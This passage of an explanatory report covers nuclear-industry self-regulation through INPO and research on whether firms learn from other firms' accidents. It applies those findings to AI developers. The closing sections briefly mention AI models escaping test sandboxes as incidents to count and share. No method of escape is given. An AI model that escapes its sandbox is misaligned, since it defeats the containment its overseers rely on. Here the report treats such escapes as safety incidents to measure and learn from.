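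Late in 1986 the Philadelphia Electric Company hired six engineers from General Electric to work alongside its operators and make them more professional. The engineers reported the operators' behaviour to managers and, when nothing changed, went to the NRC. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. People the company later interviewed described video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and one occasion when everyone in it was asleep. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) blamed plant and corporate managers as well as the operators.

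The Oil Spill Commission says that INPO's concerns prompted the shutdown, but Pate gives more of the credit to the engineers in his letter. INPO's private warnings had failed for 27 months. The commission also says that a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown, yet Peach Bottom ran for more than a year after receiving one. INPO may have become stricter since.

INPO had more influence once the plant was closed. It convened a panel of five people from the industry, who objected that the company was refusing to accept responsibility at its headquarters. In August 1987, Pate told a committee of the company's board that its recovery plan might satisfy the NRC but the changes were unlikely to last. INPO gave the plant another 5 after a visit in September.

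In a letter of January 1988, Pate complained that operators and plant managers had lost their jobs while nobody at headquarters had. He asked the company to send copies to NEIL, the NRC and the utilities that co-owned the plant. John Austin told the NRC on 29 January that the letter raised no new issues of substance, though he accepted that management was responsible. Three Mile Island Alert (2019), a campaign group, records that Austin resigned five days later.

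The NRC voted in April 1989 to let the plant restart. By then the shutdown had cost the company about $250M, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. Pate's criticism reached the board while the company was losing money every day the plant stayed closed, and it achieved much more than the same arguments had when the plant was running.

### Rancho Seco

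In December 1985 Rancho Seco's control system lost power and the reactor cooled dangerously fast. The utility kept the reactor closed for more than two years while repairing equipment and reorganising its management. It restarted the reactor in 1988, but in June 1989 Sacramento's voters chose to close it for good.

INPO says that every company running an American nuclear plant has been a member continuously since INPO began, so Sacramento's utility was a member throughout. It could use INPO's inspectors and event reports, but it still needed capable managers and enough money to survive a long shutdown. Philadelphia Electric moved the manager of its successful Limerick plant to Peach Bottom. Sacramento's utility had no second nuclear plant to take a manager from, and no other reactor earning money during the repairs.

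Over the next eight years the operators of Fort St. Vrain in Colorado, Yankee Rowe in Massachusetts, Trojan in Oregon and Maine Yankee each closed their only reactor. Costly repairs and cheaper electricity from other sources contributed to these closures, so poor safety was not the only cause. Still, the closures suggest that universal membership left small operators more exposed than large ones.

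Closures can make an industry look safer, as with self-driving cars and meat plants, but they explain little of the improvement in the table. If the ten worst of 110 reactors close, the median moves only five places in the ranking, so most of the fall from 7.3 automatic shutdowns to zero must have come from reactors that stayed open.

### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, the site of the 1977 near miss, found a hole about the size of a football in the reactor's steel lid. Boric acid from the cooling water had leaked through a crack and eaten away more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining held back the water. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water rapidly.

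The plant had been an INPO member for more than 20 years. The industry's median number of automatic shutdowns that year was zero, but this measure reveals little about slow damage that has not yet interrupted production. According to INPO's own report, several notable leaks of this kind had occurred since the early 1980s and some had corroded reactor parts, but INPO began its detailed review visits on the problem only in 2003.

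The regulator, the NRC, also missed the danger. It had wanted the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001, but let the owner, FirstEnergy, wait until February. FirstEnergy ran several reactors, so it was not a small utility that lacked the means to learn.

INPO responded quickly and across the whole industry. In 2002 it sent out a report on the damage and the weak safety culture that had allowed it, and instructed managers at every plant to study the case. By 2007 every plant had carried out the recommendations and INPO's teams had reviewed the results. INPO is the only source for this, and outsiders cannot easily check it because the inspection reports are confidential.

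Confidentiality may encourage utilities to be frank, but it also limits public scrutiny. INPO once complained to the NRC about the agency's use of performance figures to compare plants and pressure utilities. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning organisation, has criticised both bodies for inspecting some plants too gently and asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it.

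### Whether other industries could copy it

INPO worked under unusually good conditions for sharing safety practices. By 2010 it oversaw only 26 utilities, few enough for their chief executives to meet in one room. In 1979 most of these utilities had a local monopoly on selling electricity, so they could share safety methods without losing customers. The lack of competition seems to matter more for starting such a system than for keeping it going. By 2007 some utilities were competing with one another, but they still shared safety information while withholding costs and other commercial data.

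The regulator may matter more, since the NRC can close a plant, as it did at Peach Bottom. INPO tells the NRC about serious problems that a utility has failed to report, and the NRC accepts INPO's accreditation of training programmes as a way of meeting its own rules. In 2006 an independent accrediting board put 12 programmes at two plants on probation, and both plants had to improve them to keep accreditation.

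New companies are now testing how far INPO membership depends on these conditions. Camacho reported in April 2026 that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, a start-up developing very small reactors, said it was too early to commit before the NRC had settled its own approach to such reactors. Others said they might join later. TerraPower was the first advanced-reactor company to join INPO, according to the American Nuclear Society's *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*, and Camacho lists it in the supplier scheme. Most start-ups have no operating plant to insure yet, so the pressure to join may grow as they build plants. The NRC plans to inspect existing plants less often, partly because it considers the industry's own safety culture so strong. If INPO's influence depends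 on a strict regulator, fewer inspections could weaken that culture.

After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, the Oil Spill Commission recommended a body like INPO for offshore drilling. It acknowledged that oil companies were more varied than nuclear operators, guarded their technology from rivals and worried about competition law. It insisted that the new body be independent of the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's lobby group. But the industry set up its Center for Offshore Safety in 2011 as part of the institute.

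An equivalent for AI would face all of these objections. The argument for it is that AI developers also share a reputation, know more about their systems than any government does, and could lend small firms the specialists they lack. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI already have the Frontier Model Forum, but they founded it to share research and information, not to inspect one another. An engineer on loan from a competitor might see trade secrets worth billions. Aidan Gomez's warning about a cartel would apply if the largest developers wrote the standards. Many small developers also need neither a licence nor an insurer to operate, so they could decline to join. It would be easier to start by sharing incident reports. If the organiser removed the names, as INPO does with the lessons from its inspections, a company of fifteen people could learn from other developers' accidents without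 letting a rival's inspectors into its office.

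## What statistical studies find about learning from other firms' accidents

Each case so far follows one industry after one or two accidents, and any of them could be an exception. Researchers have also counted hundreds of accidents across whole industries and checked whether firms' safety records improved afterwards. Most of these studies report that firms learn from accidents, including those of other firms, and that the benefit fades within years. But a common method can show apparent learning even in random numbers, and the best-known studies treat firm size as a secondary question.

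### Separating a firm's own accidents from everyone else's

A typical study has one row of data for each firm in each year. The researcher fits an equation such as:

accident rate = *a* × (own recent accidents) + *b* × (other firms' recent accidents) + other factors

The other factors usually include the firm's size, age and profits. Firms tend to do better after their own accidents if *a* is negative, and after other firms' accidents if *b* is negative. Researchers often take a negative *b* as a sign of vicarious learning.

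Estimating *b* is much harder than estimating *a*. Suppose an industry has 20 accidents in a year, two at firm A and none at firm B. The number of accidents at other firms is then 18 for A and 20 for B, a small difference. This number varies much more from year to year, so the estimate of *b* mostly reflects whether the whole industry improved after bad years. If a regulator issues a new rule after a bad year, or manufacturers happen to introduce better equipment, every firm improves at once and the result looks like vicarious learning.

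Comparing firms only within the same year removes these shared changes. But the only difference left is between 18 and 20, and B's number is higher only because B had no accidents itself. It is better to compare firms that the same accident affected differently, such as near neighbours and distant competitors.

A negative *b* can also have several causes. Dahlin and Baum's *My Accident or Yours?* lists four ways for a railway to learn from failure. It can analyse its own accidents, imitate another railway's response, adopt the recommendations of outside investigators, or follow rules that regulators write after seeing a pattern of accidents. The last three can begin with another railway's accident.

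### Large and small airlines

In *Learning from Complexity*, Haunschild and Sullivan (2002) studied 310 American airlines from 1983 to 1997. They counted both accidents, which involve death, serious injury or substantial damage, and less serious incidents that affected or could have affected safety.

| Type of airline | Airlines | Accidents and incidents | Rate per 100,000 departures |
|---|---|---|---|
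| Large major | 12 | 531 | 1.18 |
| National | 34 | 220 | 2.48 |
| Large regional | 90 | 224 | 5.99 |
| Medium regional | 174 | 371 | 8.78 |

The medium regional airlines had about seven times the accident and incident rate of the large majors. Yet each had only about two accidents or incidents over the period, compared with 44 at each large major. The smaller airlines therefore had more to learn but less experience of their own, so other airlines' accidents should have been especially useful to them.

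Haunschild and Sullivan divided airlines into "specialists", which flew few types of aircraft, and "generalists", which flew many. As the industry's total flying experience grew, generalists' accident rates fell, but specialists' did not. This suggests that specialists made less use of other airlines' experience. When the researchers grouped the airlines in other ways, only the large major airlines appeared to rely on outside experience.

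Haunschild and Sullivan suggest that generalists had better access to information about the industry, were more likely to have departments that analysed it, and may have faced more pressure from regulators. The first two reasons fit Cohen and Levinthal's account of absorptive capacity. But the measure of outside experience was the total miles flown by all airlines, which grows every year whether or not airlines learn from each other. The large majors may instead have bought safer aircraft sooner.

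Specialisation is also different from size. Southwest was a large airline with one type of aircraft, while America West was a relatively small generalist. The study included size only as a control variable. Size had no significant effect in the main calculation after accounting for factors such as an airline's age and past accidents, though among specialists the larger airlines had lower rates.

Specialist airlines did learn from variety in their own accidents. The researchers sorted causes into 23 types, such as pilot error and poor maintenance, and scored how varied each airline's recent causes were. For four causes, the score ranges from zero if all are the same type to 1.39 if all are different. Across all airlines, an increase in variety of one standard deviation was associated with 1.66 fewer accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, compared with an average rate of 4.07.

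An executive described how two different events can reveal a shared cause. At one airline, a pilot took off without de-icing the aircraft and had an accident. Within a year, a maintenance crew forgot to replace covers on the engines, which then lost their oil in flight. The two events looked unrelated until the airline realised that its emphasis on punctuality had made both the pilot and the mechanics hurry. If both events had been de-icing accidents, the airline might just have blamed the pilots.

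### Closeness, targets and outside monitors

Kim and Miner (2007), in *Vicarious learning from the failures and near-failures of others*, compared American commercial banks that had different exposure to other institutions' failures and near-failures. They found that banks learned from these events, and that local events did more to help a bank survive. This was true whether the troubled institution was another bank or a thrift, which mainly takes savings and makes home loans.

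Comparing banks near a failure with distant ones helps separate learning from shared changes, such as a new federal rule, that affect both groups. But a failed bank's customers may move to nearby banks, and the extra business could help those banks survive even if they learned nothing from the failure. Likewise, an AI developer that wins customers from a disgraced competitor could appear to have learned from the competitor's mistakes.

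A firm's own record may also affect how much attention it pays to others. Dahlin and Baum (2007), in *Aspiration performance and railroads' patterns of learning from train wrecks and crashes*, examined the accident costs of American Class 1 freight railways from 1975 to 2001. Railways whose accident rates moved away from their targets benefited less from their own experience and more from that of other railways. Those near their targets mostly refined what they already did.

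This study covers only Class 1 railways, which are the largest, so it provides no evidence about small ones. Congress also deregulated the industry in 1980, which gave every railway a reason to change its operations at about the same time.

*No Firm Is an Island* examines how bodies that influence a whole industry after a failure, such as regulators, affected learning among large airlines worldwide from 1981 to 2011. How strongly and actively these bodies monitored airlines affected how quickly the airlines learned. That fits the nuclear industry, where INPO checks whether each plant has acted on INPO's most serious reports. This sample also leaves out small companies.

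*Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (Denrell, 2003) showed that firms can form false beliefs about good management because they mostly see the companies that survived. Suppose 100 companies skip safety testing, and 30 have accidents and close while the other 70 grow quickly. A newcomer who looks only at companies still in business will conclude that skipping tests helps a company grow. Well-publicised accidents partly correct this mistake by making the failures visible.

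### What a mine learns from another mine's accident

The best estimates of how much firms learn from others come from coal mining. Madsen (2009), in *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain*, used federal records from 1983 to 2006 covering 20,864 mines and 938 fatal accidents. His university, BYU, gives these results:

| Earlier event | Change in the chance of a fatal accident |
|---|---|
| Fatal accident at the same mine | About 85% lower for two years, then back to normal after about five |
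| Minor accident at the same mine | 7% lower for one year |
| Fatal accident at another American mine | About 2.5 to 3% lower |

Another mine's accident has a small effect at each mine, but the total effect is large. There were about 39 fatal accidents a year, so a 3% reduction prevents slightly more than one a year. The 85% reduction prevents far fewer because it applies to only one mine, and an average mine has a fatal accident once in 250 years.

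If 39 accidents a year each reduced the national risk by 3%, and the reductions multiplied, together they would cut it by about 70%, which seems too much to be the result of managers learning from the news. The timing also suggests another cause. The effect on other mines grew stronger three or four years after an accident, whereas learning from news reports should be strongest at the start. BYU attributes the later increase to tighter regulation.

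The 85% figure may have more than one explanation too. Both inspectors and a mine's own managers are likely to watch it more closely after a fatal accident. Madsen could not determine from his data why the mines improved.

### How a calculation can find learning in random numbers

Space launches seem ideal for this research because failures are obvious and fairly common. In *Failing to Learn?*, Madsen and Desai (2010) analysed more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. According to *Making the Most of Failure* in strategy+business, organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later, but they learned little from successes. The size of a failure and the organisation's earlier experience also affected how much it learned.

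*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* identifies a serious flaw in studies that compare an organisation's results with its running totals of successes and failures. For example, an organisation might make ten launches, of which the fourth and eighth fail by pure chance.

| Launch | Earlier successes | Earlier failures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 0 | Failure |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | Success |
| 8 | 6 | 1 | Failure |
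| 9 | 6 | 2 | Success |

Launches 4 and 5 both come after three successes, but launch 4 fails and launch 5 succeeds. Launches 8 and 9 follow the same pattern. This happens in any list of results, because the number of earlier successes stays the same after a failure until the next success. When a researcher compares launches with equal numbers of earlier successes, those with more earlier failures will therefore appear to do better, even if nobody has learned anything.

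The study applied the standard calculation to 1,000 random results, each with a 1% chance of failure. The calculation falsely implied that every earlier failure reduced the chance of another by three percentage points, and the result was statistically significant. The researchers repeated this with 1,000 random lists, and most gave similarly false results. This happens partly because running totals never settle around an average, and ordinary significance tests assume that they do.

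They then analysed about 112,000 liver transplants performed in the United States between 1989 and 2011. With the standard method, they found strong evidence of learning, but the effect was only about half as large as the one the same method produced in random data. They used a better method to test whether a patient's death within a day of surgery affected the next operation at the same centre. After such a death, the next patient's risk of dying within a day was about 0.7 percentage points higher, in a sample where the average risk was about 1%. Earlier deaths among the previous ten operations made no clear difference.

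Hospitals may still learn from failure, since a reform that takes a year to design would not show up in the next ten operations. But this finding weakens the evidence from space launches, because Madsen and Desai used running totals of both successes and failures. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* also lists the airline and railway studies as using similar methods, but does not recalculate their results.

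The airline study is probably less vulnerable to this critique, because Haunschild and Sullivan counted only failures from the previous three years, which is close to the remedy the critique recommends. Their main result also concerns the variety of causes rather than the number of failures. Madsen's finding that mines return to normal after five years is hard to explain by this flaw too, because a total that only grows cannot produce an effect that disappears.

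### How fast the lessons fade

Estimates of forgetting differ between industries. strategy+business reports that launch organisations kept 89% of what they had learned from a failure after one year, but only 34% of what they had learned from a success. The table extends those rates to later years, assuming organisations lose the same share each year. The last column applies the same assumption to coal miners, 37% of whom left their jobs each year.

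| Time since the event | Kept from a launch failure | Kept from a launch success | Miners still at the mine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 89% | 34% | 63% |
| 2 years | 79% | 12% | 40% |
| 5 years | 56% | Under 1% | 10% |

Half of the knowledge from a launch failure would therefore last about six years, though the study that produced the launch figures used a doubtful method. For airlines, Haunschild and Sullivan got their best predictions when they gave accidents from the previous year full weight, those from two years earlier two-thirds weight, and those from three years earlier one-third weight. Including all accidents back to 1983 made the predictions worse. Mines returned to normal after five years, which falls between these two estimates.

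Madsen was surprised that mines lost the lessons of accidents so quickly and thought staff turnover was one reason. At 37% turnover a year, only about a tenth of the people who experienced an accident would still work at the mine five years later, which is consistent with this explanation. But it does not prove that turnover is the cause, since inspectors' attention and managers' fear would fade over the same period.

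Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, studied another kind of forgetting, in which drug companies swing between safety and innovation after serious errors. This could happen without a company losing any employees, because its managers can move money and attention to new products once the danger seems to have passed. Better records would help a company that forgets because employees leave, but would do little for one whose managers remember the accident and have changed their priorities.

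Blame can speed up the loss, partly because dismissing the people involved in a failure removes those who know most about what went wrong. Madsen recommends that investigators concentrate on what happened instead of on whom to punish. In University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), Vinit Desai similarly warns that managers may fire people after a failure when they should be learning from it.

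Even written knowledge may not reach a new company. SpaceX's first rocket, Falcon 1, failed three times before it succeeded. According to The Space Review's *All things old are new again*, some of the causes resembled failures of rockets that had first flown decades earlier. SpaceX had not experienced those failures itself, so it had to find the old reports and recognise that they applied to its own design.

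### The missing comparison by size

The airline study comes closest to answering whether small firms learn less from others, but it mainly compared airlines with simple fleets to airlines with varied ones. To test the effect of size directly, a researcher would need to estimate *b* separately for small and large firms. A clearly negative *b* for large firms only would support the view that incidents mainly improve the companies already doing the most.

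Data breaches would be a good subject for such a test because companies of every size use similar software and face similar attacks. The researcher could compare what a breached company's competitors spent on security before and after the news, grouping them by size. Companies in unrelated industries would show how much security spending was rising anyway.

Government surveys that report cyber security by business size, such as Britain's, could provide a baseline. On their own they cannot link a change to a particular breach, because insurers' demands, new laws and new kinds of attack affect many businesses at once. Spending is also an imperfect measure, because a small company can pay more for the same software without becoming safer, or become safer by turning on a free protection.

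### What could apply to AI developers

The finding about closeness probably applies to AI companies too, though for them closeness is more likely to mean sharing a supplier or using similar systems than being in the same city. Anthropic's disclosure in July was especially relevant to Meta, because Irregular had run tests for both. A fifteen-person company that adapts an open-weight model and never runs cyberattack tests would have less to copy from Anthropic or Meta.

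Outside monitors should also be important for AI developers, since their importance does not depend on what a company makes. Varied causes should be valuable too. A small developer may have only one or two incidents of its own, but from a shared collection of anonymous reports it could learn that a leaking sandbox and an ignored alarm both resulted from a rushed release.

The evidence on near misses is less consistent. Banks learned from other banks' near-failures, but strategy+business reports that launch organisations learned little from their own near misses. When the space shuttle Atlantis lost a piece of insulation and returned safely, NASA investigated only briefly. The same fault then destroyed Columbia and killed its crew of seven. A shuttle that lands safely is easier to mistake for a success than a bank that almost fails. A sandbox escape that harms nobody could be treated as a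 failure or a success, depending partly on whether the developer reports it as an incident or an odd test result.

The numerical estimates are much less likely to apply to AI. A coal mine does similar work for years, so a precaution against roof falls stays useful for as long as people remember it. AI developers replace their models every few months, so a lesson can become obsolete before anyone forgets it. The five-year estimate from mining may be too optimistic for AI, unless the lesson is a general habit such as checking for open connections before each test.

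Testing is one part of AI development that resembles flying, because developers run the same kinds of test many thousands of times. If developers of different sizes reported sandbox escapes per 100,000 runs, researchers could compare their rates before and after an incident, much as Haunschild and Sullivan compared airlines by departures. They would need the number of runs and escapes, and a common definition of an escape. Otherwise, a developer that looks for escapes more carefully would appear to have become less safe.
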